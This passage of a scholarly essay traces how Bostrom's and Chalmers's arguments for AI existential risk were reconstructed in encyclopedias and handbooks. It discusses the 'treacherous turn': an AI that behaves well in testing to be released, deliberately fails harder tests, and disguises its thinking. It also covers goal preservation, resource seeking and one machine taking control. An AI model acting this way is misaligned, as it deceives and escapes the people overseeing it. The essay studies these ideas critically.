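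But if a takeoff lasts for decades, Bostrom thinks several projects would very likely go through it in parallel, so none of them would necessarily have an overwhelming lead. Chalmers's conclusion allows for a takeoff that slow, so it could be true even if Bostrom's second step is false. A writer who uses Chalmers to establish that superintelligence is coming therefore still has to explain why one machine would end up in control.

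The fifth step is what Bostrom calls the *treacherous turn*. Developers might plan to keep an AI in a closed environment and release it only if it behaves well. But an AI with bad goals would also behave well there, to get released. It might deliberately fail some of the harder tests to hide how capable it was. Bostrom imagines years in which self-driving cars and military robots become safer as they become more intelligent. People reasonably conclude that smarter AI is safer, and then they build a machine smart enough to deceive them.

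Deception isn't essential. A machine told to make its project's sponsor happy might do so for years by being helpful and making money, until it worked out that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would be more reliable.

The argument gives us less reason to trust good behaviour, but no positive reason to think that a well-behaved machine has bad goals. John Danaher, an academic lawyer who discussed the book on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), thought that accepting the argument had serious implications, since no amount of testing could rule out a treacherous turn and we might already have built a dangerous machine without knowing it. This is a problem for anyone who relies on behaviour alone. Researchers could also look inside the machine, but Bostrom replies that a sufficiently intelligent one might realise this and disguise its thinking.

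### What the first summaries changed

Danaher said that Bostrom had not set out the argument formally, so Danaher wrote it out in numbered premises. He kept the book's cautious claim that the first superintelligence *could* have both the power and a reason to do things that lead to human extinction. He treated the treacherous turn as a reply to an objection.

Gregor Betz reconstructed the argument differently in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), with a map linking the book's claims to its chapters. He uses the fast takeoff mainly to show that superintelligence is a serious possibility this century, which is a separate question from whether one machine would get ahead of the others. He leaves out the treacherous turn. He also reaches a stronger intermediate conclusion than Danaher, that a superintelligent system is *likely* to take control of all the resources on Earth, which would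 lead to the extinction of human civilisation as we know it.

Readers also changed the conclusion. In the first edition, Bostrom wrote that "a plausible default outcome" is existential catastrophe. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow misquotes this as "the default outcome" in *Instrumental Divergence*, although Gallow adds that most of Bostrom's claims are hedged. The difference matters because a plausible outcome need not be the most probable one, and Gallow's main criticism is that Bostrom has not shown catastrophe to be the default.

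The treacherous turn also circulated on its own. In the book's definition, the AI strikes, forms a "singleton" (a single power with no rivals), and then remakes the world according to its goals. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt on a Manchester University website, omits the singleton. Its readers learn that an AI might deceive its makers, but not why one AI would be able to overpower everybody.

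### Gallow's randomly chosen goals

Gallow concentrates on the fourth step. For the sake of argument, he grants Bostrom that a superintelligence, whom he names Sia, will have desires, and that without careful planning we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. He then uses decision theory to calculate what she would probably choose.

Gallow begins by separating two claims that Bostrom's definition treats as one. Resources might be useful to Sia if she had them, but it doesn't follow that she will try to get them. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire, but he isn't trying to become one, because he values his time more and would probably fail. Thorstad also separates the two claims in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom also needs an account of what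 it is to "promote" a goal.

Gallow's model assigns each possible outcome a number for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. Her desires are random if we expect the same number for every outcome, the true number is as likely to be above that expectation as below it, and learning one number gives us no information about the others. Gallow proves that, given any two actions, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. If her only options are to buy more computers or not, she is equally likely to choose either.

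With more options, or a series of decisions, she does favour some kinds of choice. Gallow finds three such biases:

- She is somewhat more likely to pick actions whose results are predictable. He doubts that this helps Bostrom, since becoming more intelligent probably makes her future less predictable.
- She tends to keep her options open. Suppose that a different prize is available each day for ten days, that she has to take exactly one, and that she decides on a plan in advance. Only one of her ten plans is to take the first prize. If each plan is equally likely to be her favourite, she will wait on the first day nine times out of ten.
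- She tends to keep her present desires. Suppose that she can either keep them and choose between two prizes, or change them and be certain to take the first prize. There are three possible outcomes: two in which she keeps her desires and one in which she changes them. If each is equally likely to be the one she wants most, she will keep her desires two times out of three.

Gallow therefore finds support for only one of the five subgoals on Bostrom's list, keeping one's goals. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute even that one in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, where they argue that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals.

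Gallow also warns against treating a preference for more options as a wish to survive. In his example, Sia can make a safe choice, which keeps her alive but ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. Since most possible plans begin with a round of roulette, a Sia with randomly chosen desires will probably play. In his view, the three biases support Bostrom's conclusion weakly at best.

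This seems too hard on Bostrom. Money and computing power usually give their owner more options, so a bias towards having options should often be a bias towards acquiring them. The proof about pairs of actions doesn't rule this out. If nine of Sia's ten possible plans begin with buying computers, she could be equally likely to prefer each of the ten and still buy computers nine times out of ten. When a reader made a similar argument about a particular game, Gallow answered that he wasn't at all confident what randomly drawn desires would lead to in that game. The strength of the effect in real situations depends on how many extra plans the resources allow and what she must give up to get them.

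A more important reply is that real systems don't get their goals at random. Gallow raises this point and puts it aside. If people train Sia for a task, he says, she is more likely to want to do that task than to have any of the other desires she could have had. Real goals also tend to be more regular than random ones. A machine that is pleased with ten theorems will probably be more pleased with eleven. Under Gallow's assumptions, it could love ten theorems, hate eleven and love twelve, so extra computers would be as likely to disappoint it as to please it.

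Convergence is therefore stronger for goals like the theorem prover's than Gallow's results suggest. But the same reply is a problem for Bostrom, because his third step relies on the goals being random or very simple unless designers make a special effort. If training usually produces roughly the goal the designers intended, the machine may have a limited goal, such as Gallow's example of delivering a quart of milk as soon as possible, and stopping to gather resources would only make the milk late. So whether the fourth step applies to a real system depends on what training produces, which neither Bostrom's thesis nor Gallow's proofs can settle. Gallow ends by calling for empirical work on the desires that future AI systems are likely to have.

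A machine that wants power need not want to exterminate anyone. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare it to a state, which can seek power without destroying every rival, perhaps because it cares at least a little about people elsewhere.

### The Cambridge handbook chapter

In the same year as the book, Cambridge University Press published *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Keith Frankish and William Ramsey. Its chapter on ethics, *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky 2014), gave students an early chance to meet Bostrom's ideas about dangerous machines in a reference work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had been writing about the risks of self-improving AI for years. He and Bostrom had a draft by 2011, before either of Bostrom's theses appeared in *Minds and Machines*.

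*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, in its draft form (Bostrom and Yudkowsky 2011), devotes about four of its eighteen pages to superintelligence. The chapter opens with a bank whose software rejects black mortgage applicants although it was not given their race. It then discusses how engineers could make a general-purpose AI safe, whether machines could have moral status, and how to treat minds that can copy themselves or think a thousand times faster than we do.

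In those four pages, Bostrom and Yudkowsky present Good's intelligence explosion as the classic hypothesis and give Bostrom's definition of existential risk. They say that superintelligence is such a risk and that humanity might be replaced by nothing of value, but also that superintelligence could solve many of today's problems. They make no argument about how fast the takeoff would be or whether one machine would gain control of the world. Their description of a vast range of possible AI designs comes close to the orthogonality thesis, and they suggest answering anyone who asks whether AIs will be good or evil with "Exactly which AI design are you talking about?" But they don't claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

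Goal preservation is the only one of the five convergent subgoals that appears in the chapter, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky present it as a reason for hope. Gandhi, they write, would not knowingly take a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. A machine with good values would similarly have reason to keep them when it rewrote itself, so its designers' initial choices could have lasting effects. They do not mention that a machine with bad values would have the same reason to keep those. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats goal preservation as part of the danger.

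The draft does not discuss a treacherous turn either, or any machine that deceives its testers. It says that engineers will have to verify what an AI is trying to do, because they cannot check how it behaves in every situation, but the concern there is situations that nobody foresaw.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's last worry is that machines could keep our own values too faithfully, which is a different problem from a machine that takes our atoms to compute digits of pi. If Archimedes had built a lasting AI with the moral code of ancient Greece, it would have approved of slavery, and people today probably have moral blind spots of their own. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that building an AI that becomes more ethical than its makers is perhaps the ultimate challenge of machine ethics.

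It is correct to cite the chapter for the claim that superintelligence is an existential risk, but a reader who follows the reference will find little of Bostrom's argument for it. The printed chapter's bibliography includes neither *The Superintelligent Will* nor Chalmers's paper on the singularity; its only work by Chalmers is his 1996 book on consciousness. The recommended further reading, however, changed from an older paper by Bostrom on the future of human evolution in the 2011 version to *Superintelligence* in the printed one.

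## 2018 to 2021: the first encyclopedia entries

In 2021, three entries in free encyclopedias of philosophy covered the arguments about AI risk. Two were in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: a 2018 entry on artificial intelligence, which discussed them in its closing section, and Vincent Müller's April 2020 entry on the ethics of AI, which devoted a part to them. The third was an ethics entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. All three credit Good and cite both Chalmers's 2010 paper and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but they use these works for different purposes, and only the 2018 entry contains numbered premises.

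### Chalmers's premises without the qualifiers

Selmer Bringsjord, who works on logic-based AI, and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Artificial Intelligence*. Most of it is about the field's history, its techniques and whether a machine could have a mind. They discuss the singularity in the final section, after recalling failed forecasts such as Herbert Simon's 1956 promise that machines able to match the human mind were "just around the corner".

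In 2012 Bringsjord and two co-authors had called belief in the singularity "fideistic", meaning held on faith, without proof or good evidence. They did not claim that the singularity would never happen. The encyclopedia does not include this charge, although Bringsjord and Govindarajulu recommend the collection in which it appeared as an "extensive, balanced analysis". Their wording still shows some impatience, as when they describe what the machines will do "as the story goes".

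They distinguish two arguments for the singularity. One, which they associate with the roboticist Hans Moravec and with Kurzweil, extrapolates from the growing speed of computers. They criticise such predictions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Artificial Intelligence*. A Turing machine, the idealised computer of mathematical theory, has unlimited memory and can run as fast as anyone likes, yet programming one to do something difficult is still difficult. The other is Good's, in the form that Chalmers gave it, and they call it the "Good-Chalmers argument". Their version differs from the original in every line:

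| Chalmers | Bringsjord and Govindarajulu |
|---|---|
| Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI | There will be AI, created by humans and equal to them in intelligence |
| If there is AI, then soon after, absent defeaters, there will be AI+ | If there is AI, there will be AI+, created by AI |
| If there is AI+, then soon after, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ | If there is AI+, there will be AI++, created by AI+ |
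| Therefore, before too long, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ | Therefore there will be AI++, which means that the singularity will occur |

Dropping "absent defeaters" makes the argument easier to attack, because a nuclear war that ended computer research for good would refute the new first premise but not Chalmers's. But dropping the phrases about time makes it easier to defend, because the conclusion would be true even if superintelligence took ten thousand years to arrive.

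The argument's last line needs the time limits that Bringsjord and Govindarajulu removed. They define the singularity as the point at which AI passes human intelligence and then immediately starts making itself rapidly smarter. If machines took millennia to get from AI+ to AI++, the three premises could all be true without a singularity in this sense. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu say the argument certainly appears to be formally valid, but it is valid only as far as "there will be AI++".

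The Stanford version also adds a requirement that AI itself create AI+. Chalmers's premises do not specify who builds the better machine, and his defence of the second premise relies on a method that people could improve. If human engineers built AI+ first with a better training method, Chalmers's second premise would be true but the encyclopedia's would be false.

Their main objection concerns the words they added. They find the idea of one class of machines creating a more powerful class unclear, and say that neither Good nor Chalmers explains it rigorously. They also cite a mathematical result that a computing machine at one level cannot create a machine at a higher level. For example, a linear-bounded automaton, whose memory is limited by the length of its input, cannot create a Turing machine. The request for a clearer account is fair, but the theorem does not bear on Chalmers's argument.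 The theorem's levels depend on which problems a machine could ever solve, however long it took, whereas Chalmers ranks machines by how intelligently they behave. A chess program can beat its predecessor while staying on the same mathematical level, and AI, AI+ and AI++ could all be ordinary computer programs.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu say that judging whether the premises are true would take them far beyond the scope of their entry. That is restrained, given Bringsjord's earlier writing.

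### From the singularity to Bostrom's conclusion

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu note that the Good-Chalmers argument leaves open whether AI++ would be kind, hostile or generous. For the pessimistic answer they turn first to the computer scientist Bill Joy, whose 2000 article in *Wired* they treat as the classic source. They consider his reasoning weak. As they summarize it, research in some area might lead to a certain situation, that situation might lead to disaster, and therefore we ought to forbid the research. They point out that, with the help of an imaginative novelist, one could use the same pattern to argue for banning any science.

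They then ask what professional philosophers have to offer, and quote one passage from *Superintelligence*. The passage is Bostrom's own summary of his case, covering the first superintelligence's power over the future, its possibly alien goals and its reasons to acquire resources without limit. Readers therefore get the substance of the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, but not their names or any of the arguments for them. The bibliography lists the 2014 book but not the 2012 paper in which Bostrom named both theses. The page number given for the quotation, 416, is probably a mistake for 116.

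They think the most vulnerable premise in Bostrom's argument is that the first superintelligence will arrive at all, and they suggest that the Good-Chalmers argument might support it. Müller and Cannon later connected Chalmers and Bostrom in much the same way in their two-premise version. The connection is natural, but Chalmers gives no reason to expect one machine to end up in control, and the encyclopedia passage assumes one will. The argument also has other weak points. Gallow grants for the sake of argument that superintelligence will arrive, and attacks the move from a machine's goals to its behaviour.

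Bringsjord and Govindarajulu discuss only one critic of Bostrom, Searle, who reviewed *Superintelligence* in 2014. Searle argued that a malicious machine would have to be conscious, and that machines are not conscious, so there is nothing to worry about. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu answer that engineers build machines to turn inputs into suitable actions, whether or not the machine really wants anything. A machine without feelings can beat a person at chess, and it could also kill people in a war.

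This is a good reply, but Bringsjord and Govindarajulu could have given a simpler one. In Bostrom's argument, a machine that wanted only to calculate digits of pi might destroy us without any malice. By letting Searle's description stand, they leave the impression that Bostrom fears machines that hate us. Earlier in the entry, they had themselves described warnings like his as being about "future conscious, malevolent machines".

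### Müller's section on the singularity

Müller's entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers ten debates in the ethics of AI and robotics, from privacy to the singularity (section 2.10). Section 2.10 covers risk in much more detail than the 2018 entry, with separate parts on superintelligence, existential risk and how people might keep control. The version discussed here predates the March 2026 rewrite.

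Müller first states the idea in prose. He says that if AI reaches human level, it could develop AI that surpasses that level, and these "superintelligent" systems would quickly improve themselves or build something even more intelligent. He turns Chalmers's first premise into an "if", so he doesn't have to predict that AI will reach human level. He also merges Chalmers's AI+ and AI++, because he calls anything above human level superintelligent.

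That merger hides the hardest part of the argument. If each gain were half the one before, every machine in the series could count as superintelligent in Müller's sense without any explosion. Chalmers defined AI++ as something far beyond the most intelligent human, so he had to argue that the gains would not shrink in this way. Müller's readers would not know that this step needed an argument.

Müller quotes Good's paragraph, including its condition about control, and then describes Kurzweil's "optimistic argument from acceleration". Computing power has doubled about every two years since 1970, and Kurzweil expected this to produce the singularity by 2045. Müller adds that spending on AI had also grown. According to the estimate he cites, the computing power used to train AI systems rose 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, whereas a doubling every two years would have increased it sevenfold.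 To show how badly people judge exponential growth, he asks how far 30 steps would take you if the first was a metre long and each was double the last. He answers that you would reach the Moon, but the total is about 1.07 million kilometres, nearly three times that distance.

He then introduces Chalmers as the source of "a common version of this argument" that uses intelligence in place of raw computing power. This wrongly suggests that Chalmers was improving on Kurzweil's argument. Chalmers started from Good, thought software was a bigger obstacle than hardware, and left open whether the outcome would be good. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, who were less friendly to the subject, described the relationship more accurately when they kept the argument from computer speed separate from Good's.

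Chalmers's paper had already addressed two of the objections in Müller's section. Müller says that the singularity might never happen because of contingent events, "including people actively preventing it". Chalmers had allowed for this in his premises with the words "absent defeaters". Müller also objects that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to treat intelligence as a single scale on which every agent has a place. Chalmers had offered a version of his argument for people with this doubt. Müller mentions neither point, since he gives Chalmers one sentence in this discussion.

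### One sentence on orthogonality

Müller says the argument from superintelligence to risk has to assume that superintelligence does not imply benevolence. He contrasts this assumption with the Kantian tradition, in which a more rational being would understand morality better and be better able to act on it. He covers the orthogonality thesis in one sentence, writing that rationality and morality are "entirely independent dimensions" in arguments for risk, and that some authors argue for this explicitly under the name of orthogonality.

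Müller's sentence slightly misstates Bostrom's thesis. Bostrom defined intelligence narrowly, so he could accept that a fully rational being would be moral, but Müller's wording implies that he denied it.

Müller's word "independent" also changes the claim. Bostrom holds that nearly any combination of intelligence and goal is possible. People can be tall and light or short and heavy, but height and weight are not independent, since taller people are usually heavier. Similarly, more intelligent machines might usually have better goals even if every combination were possible. Evidence of such a tendency would count against Müller's wording of the thesis but not against Bostrom's.

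A careless reader could also think that Chalmers holds the Kantian view, because Müller cites two pages of Chalmers's 2010 paper immediately after describing it. Chalmers discusses the view but leans towards Hume.

Müller writes that superintelligent systems may well have preferences that conflict with human existence, and that they might end it deliberately or simply because they do not care. He never names the instrumental convergence thesis or gives Bostrom's reason to expect the conflict, which is that systems with very different goals would all need to survive and acquire resources. The example of a machine that makes paperclips appears later, in the part on control, alongside King Midas as a case of somebody getting what they asked for and regretting it. A reader could conclude that the problem is choosing a silly goal, and that a sensible one would be safe.

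Müller calls the participants in the singularity debate technophiles, notes that they sympathise with ideas such as uploading people into computers, and finds "clear religious undertones" in some of the speculation. Bringsjord had made a similar comparison to religion when he called the believers fideists. But Müller still defends the discussion. He argues that someone may have good reasons to think the singularity will not happen and be wrong, and that the stakes are so high that it is worth discussing even at a very low probability. This conclusion supports none of the premises in Chalmers's or Bostrom's arguments, so a person could accept it and still think that both arguments fail.

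### What changed after the 2019 draft

Müller put drafts online and publicised them by e-mail to all the authors cited at the time whom he could locate. One that he prepared for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, dated 3 October 2019 and marked "near-final", shows what he altered in the last months:

| Topic | Draft, October 2019 | Published entry, April 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the singularity | One of three main parts | Last of ten debates |
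| Chalmers's version | "Now used more commonly" | "A common version" |
| Intelligent agents | Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to assume they are "well-ordered" | Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to assume they are "totally-ordered" |
| Self-preservation | A goal that people typically imagine superintelligent systems having | Not mentioned |
| Discussing an unlikely singularity | Justified if the probability is "not too low" | Justified even if the probability is very low |

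In the draft, Müller divided the subject into the ethics of using AI, the ethics of AI systems themselves, and the singularity, which he kept apart because it concerned both. The final version has a single list of debates. The singularity became one item on that list, but most of its text survived, with the same three parts under the same titles. Müller does not give a reason for the change. The referees may have wanted it, or he may have found a single list easier to use.

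The new description of Chalmers is rightly more cautious. The claim that his argument had overtaken Kurzweil's needed figures on how often people used it, and Müller gave none in either version. The change to "totally-ordered" corrects the mathematics. An order is total if any two members can be compared, which is what the criticism requires. A well-ordering also requires every group, even an infinite one, to have a lowest member, and nothing in the debate depends on that.

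The deleted remark about self-preservation was the closest Müller had come to describing instrumental convergence, though he had the idea slightly wrong. He presented survival as one more goal that people imagine such systems having, whereas Bostrom argues that it follows from their other goals, because a machine that has been switched off cannot pursue them.

He weakened the argument by cutting the passage on probability. In the draft he explained that a small chance of an enormous loss can matter more than a large chance of a small one, but that there must be some lower limit on the probability. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, while a one-in-a-trillion chance amounts to less than a hundredth of one. Somewhere between the two, the risk stops being worth discussing. The published version contains neither the reasoning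 nor the limit, so a hostile reader could say that it would justify discussing any large enough disaster, however absurd.

### The Internet Encyclopedia: a quotation and a paperclip machine

John-Stewart Gordon and Sven Nyholm wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The page has no date, but 2021 is the most likely year because its newest references are from then and it lists several 2020 articles as available only online, ahead of print. Gordon had written about the moral status of robots, and Nyholm about self-driving cars and relationships with machines. They give those topics more room than the singularity, which shares a section with the problem of aligning AI with human values.

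Their account of the argument consists of Good's paragraph, which they call "the underlying argument" and quote up to the claim that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention we need ever make. They end the quotation with a full stop where Good had a comma, so readers can't tell from the page that a condition about control followed. They add no premises and do not mention that the argument moves from what a machine could do to what it would do.

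This section does not mention Chalmers. Gordon and Nyholm cite his 2010 paper once, near the beginning of the entry, in brackets with works by Vernor Vinge and Kurzweil, as a source for the term "technological singularity". None of his premises appear, and the citation gives readers no indication that the paper contains the most careful version of the argument they have just read.

Gordon and Nyholm give more space to how superintelligence might come about and how to make it safe. Kurzweil expects it to come from faster hardware, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks it needs conceptual breakthroughs in fields such as language and learning. They set out Russell's three rules for designing safe AI, under which a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what these are, and learn about them from human behaviour. They then raise Iason Gabriel's question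 of whose values a machine should follow, given that reasonable people disagree.

Gordon and Nyholm take the paperclip machine from Bostrom. They first explain that he understands superintelligence as a very powerful capacity to achieve whatever aims a system has. This is closer to Bostrom's meaning than Müller's discussion of rationality and morality, though Gordon and Nyholm do not use the word "orthogonality". Their machine aims to make as many paperclips as possible, and removing human beings might help because it would make more space.

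The example Gordon and Nyholm chose is memorable, but in Bostrom's argument it illustrates a general claim, that almost any goal would give a machine reasons to take what we need to live. Without that claim, it is a story about one badly chosen goal. Gordon and Nyholm draw the natural lesson from it, that designers should give such machines the right goals. They do not mention that a machine with the wrong goals might behave well under testing and hide its real aims.

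They also don't reach a verdict. They say some commentators think the danger is a myth, while others, such as the philosopher Toby Ord, think AI is among the main reasons humanity's future is at stake. They are much less cautious about timing. In their opening paragraph they place the singularity, along with mass unemployment and space colonisation, in a period "starting with the 2100s", without giving a source or argument. That date now looks much too late to rely on, since METR and other researchers were reporting in 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research and might soon do so enough to start an intelligence explosion.

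### Who wrote the entries

Of the three entries, only Müller's refers to Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). This could be because he had already worked with Bostrom. According to the bibliography of his draft, he had edited the issue of *Minds and Machines* that contained the paper. The two had also surveyed experts on the future of AI, and his entry cites the results. In his acknowledgments he thanks Russell and Danaher, who had both written about superintelligence, and his doctoral student Michael Cannon, with whom he later wrote the two-premise version.

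Müller's treatment of Bostrom is rather cool, so it would be unfair to infer that he was promoting a friend's argument. Encyclopedia editors want authors who know the people in their field, and in 2020 the field was small. Müller complains that *Superintelligence* does not discuss intelligence at any length, and he says that the assumptions behind the argument have not been investigated in detail. One possible reason he gives for practitioners dismissing the singularity is that there are good reasons to think current research is unlikely to lead to superintelligence, and he cites his own work for those reasons. Similarly, Bringsjord had publicly accused believers in the singularity of relying on faith, yet the entry he co-wrote contains the only numbered statement of their argument.

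These connections make the agreement between entries less informative. The two ethics entries share Good, Kurzweil, Bostrom and Russell, as well as Luciano Floridi's dismissal of the singularity as a myth. Gordon and Nyholm list Müller's entry first among excellent introductions and refer readers to it for a similar selection of debates. Nyholm had sent Müller detailed written comments on it before publication. Gordon and Nyholm did not simply copy Müller, or they would have had Good's full sentence. But they knew his selection well, so their choice of the same names is weak evidence that other philosophers would have chosen them.

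The 2018 entry looks more independent. It does not appear in the references of Müller's 2019 draft or of Gordon and Nyholm's entry. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also give the last page of Good's paper as 38 instead of 88, while Gordon and Nyholm give the correct page. Chalmers's paper appears in both the 2018 entry and Müller's, and this is stronger evidence of its standing among philosophers than its reappearance in the Internet Encyclopedia.

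## 2020 to 2024: Oxford handbook chapters and the two-premise version

*The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (Dubber, Pasquale and Das, 2020) gave students a printed alternative to the free encyclopedias. It came out in July 2020, about ten weeks after Müller's Stanford entry, with 44 chapters and nearly 900 pages. Markus Dubber, one of the editors, liked the Oxford handbook series because it offered an "opportunity to define the canon of the field and also shape it" (University of Toronto Faculty of Law, 2020).

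The case for catastrophic risk was hardly part of that canon. No chapter is about it. The titles cover fairness, transparency, consent, race and gender, and the use of AI in transport, medicine, policing and migration. The index lists existential risk only under superintelligence, on pages 489 to 491. Those pages come near the end of a chapter by the economist Anton Korinek, *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which is mainly about inequality and the side effects of AI. Korinek discusses existential risk together with externalities, the costs that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it. This is a natural view for an economist, since a company that built a dangerous system would bear only a tiny share of the loss.

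Elsewhere the index has only scattered references. It lists Good and the singularity hypothesis on two pages of a chapter on the ethics of AI ethics, and the control problem on one page of a chapter about merging with machines. The only entry for *Superintelligence* leads to a chapter on anthropology. There are no entries for Bostrom, Chalmers or orthogonality. An index can miss a passing mention, but it is unlikely to miss a full statement of the argument.

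### Vold and Harris's four premises

The Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics, edited by Carissa Véliz, does have a chapter on the subject. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, describe three routes to catastrophe: people lose control of a powerful system, countries or companies race to build one, or somebody uses AI as a weapon. They give most space to loss of control because it is the only danger of the three that is peculiar to AI. Its argument, they write, is rarely if ever laid out explicitly, and they name Chalmers's paper and an article by Danaher as the closest attempts. Their own version has four premises and three conclusions:

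1. It is possible to build an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage over every other form of intelligence.
2. If a system has that advantage over human intelligence, people may be unable to control it.
3. So it is possible to build a system that people cannot control.
4. What an AI system is capable of is logically independent of its goals.
5. So it is possible to build a system that people cannot control and whose goals conflict with human values.
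6. AI systems will probably converge on subgoals that are harmful to human interests.
7. So it is possible to build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence.

Lines 4 and 6 come from Bostrom's two theses, and the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" is also his. Vold and Harris explain in a note that they use the phrase to mean abilities well above the human level in some relevant area, whereas Bostrom meant a lead large enough for world domination. Their first premise is therefore much easier to accept than Bostrom's, and they do not need a fast takeoff to support it. They add that people could lose control without an intelligence explosion, for instance if a fairly narrow system ran something as important as the stock market or military decisions.

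The step to line 5 has a gap like the one Bostrom acknowledged in his footnote. Great power and bad goals may be logically compatible, but line 5 is about what people could actually build.

Line 6 goes further than Bostrom's thesis that most goals would give a machine reason to gather resources. He argued separately that a sufficiently powerful machine might do better by taking our resources than by cooperating, and Vold and Harris put both claims into a single premise. They illustrate it with the paperclip machine, but concede that such scenarios tempt readers to dismiss the whole subject as science fiction. They suggest treating the scenarios as toy examples of a broader worry about powerful systems with the wrong aims.

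The conclusion is also much weaker than Bostrom's "plausible default outcome". Someone could accept the whole argument and still think the danger negligible. Vold and Harris say the probability is very low, although they say at the start that they will not assign probabilities. None of their premises bears on how low it is.

They answer several objections. One is that a machine able to improve itself might not do so, and they reply that self-improvement is among Bostrom's convergent subgoals. Another is that improvement might stop. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that all intelligence may run into a "wall" of growing complexity, which might partly explain why animals with bigger brains than ours are not cleverer. Here they borrow Chalmers's defeaters, but they count diminishing returns as a reason for a machine to choose not to improve itself, whereas for Chalmers diminishing returns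 would threaten a premise of the argument.

A third objection is that the argument imagines machines with human emotions. Vold and Harris reply with Stephen Hawking's example of an engineer who does not hate ants but floods an anthill to build a dam. Their reply corrects the impression left by the 2018 Stanford entry, which answered Searle without saying that Bostrom's machine needs no malice.

Vold and Harris later partly undo the correction. They describe the control problem as an indirect risk, meaning that people would die from consequences such as ruined habitats rather than being killed by the machine directly. When other researchers imagine an AI that wipes out humanity to stop people interfering with its plans, Vold and Harris classify it as a malicious machine and say that it seems to need something like consciousness. But such an AI needs no more malice than Hawking's engineer does,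 because Bostrom's argument would lead us to expect a machine to stop interference from people who might thwart its goal.

They mostly add practical detail to Bostrom. Even someone who knew how to build a safe system would have to decide whose values to give it, state them completely, and allow for the fact that our values are imperfect and may improve. A robot vacuum cleaner that earns points for collecting dirt may learn to dump the dirt and collect it again. They do not mention the treacherous turn, in which a machine behaves well in order to pass its tests.

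### Races and weapons

Vold and Harris also take part of their account of AI races from Bostrom. Suppose engineers can install a safety mechanism only when a system is nearly finished, and installing it takes months. A company that stops to install it may lose its lead to one that doesn't. The same can happen if the mechanism makes the system slower. A company far ahead of its rivals could delay without losing its lead, so a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one. Races therefore make the control problem worse by removing some of the pauses that might have prevented it.

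Rivalry could also cause a war in which AI plays only a small part. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being unable to find and destroy all of the other's weapons, including those on submarines. If AI made submarines easy to track, a country might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. It could feel the same pressure if it wrongly believed that its enemy could track its submarines.

Vold and Harris discuss weapons briefly, noting that people could use AI to launch missiles or design a virus, and that lethal drones could make wars easier to start. They regard these dangers as serious, though AI would usually be only one of several causes. The dangers from the race and from weapons do not depend on the orthogonality thesis, so a reader who rejected Bostrom's argument entirely would still have reason to worry about both.

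### The argument in two premises

A much shorter reconstruction appeared in the philosophy journal Ratio. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, call it the standard argument:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control. (The singularity claim.)
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (The orthogonality thesis.)
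3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They say they built the argument from "rough indications in the literature", chiefly Good, Bostrom and Russell. They mention Chalmers as one of several authors who summarise the discussion, and use none of his premises. But their claim that superintelligence is coming is Chalmers's conclusion without the time limits or the qualifier "absent defeaters". The table shows where each part came from.

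| Claim | Chalmers | Bostrom | Müller and Cannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence will or may well come | Conclusion of his numbered argument | Argued in the opening chapters of the book | First half of premise 1 |
| People would lose control of it | Discussed after the argument | Argued from a fast takeoff and a decisive lead | Second half of premise 1 |
| It could have almost any goal | Left open, leaning towards yes | Orthogonality thesis | Premise 2 |
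| Most goals would bring it into conflict with us | Not argued in general | Instrumental convergence, plus its power | Not a premise |

Neither Chalmers nor Bostrom had put the case this way. Bostrom spent several chapters on why one machine might escape control, and the new version covers that with the words "would be out of human control". This claim is stronger than Bostrom needed, since he argued that a superintelligence could escape control. It is also stronger than the claim by Vold and Harris, who wrote only that people "may not" be able to control one. The short version also omits Bostrom's reason for expecting many different goals to be dangerous. Without it, the premises show that a superintelligence might have a deadly goal, but they don't show how often that would happen.

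The formulation's brevity probably helped it spread. Two months after the paper appeared online, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He called the three lines "the AI xrisk argument" and agreed that they capture an important aspect of how many researchers think. He traced the first premise to Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control, the second to Bostrom, and the whole argument, in a less explicit form, to a 2008 chapter by Yudkowsky. He did not mention Chalmers's argument. His agreement carries some weight because he thought the argument sound and had defended it in writing, but it is not entirely independent, since Müller and Cannon thank him for comments on a draft.

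### One word, two meanings

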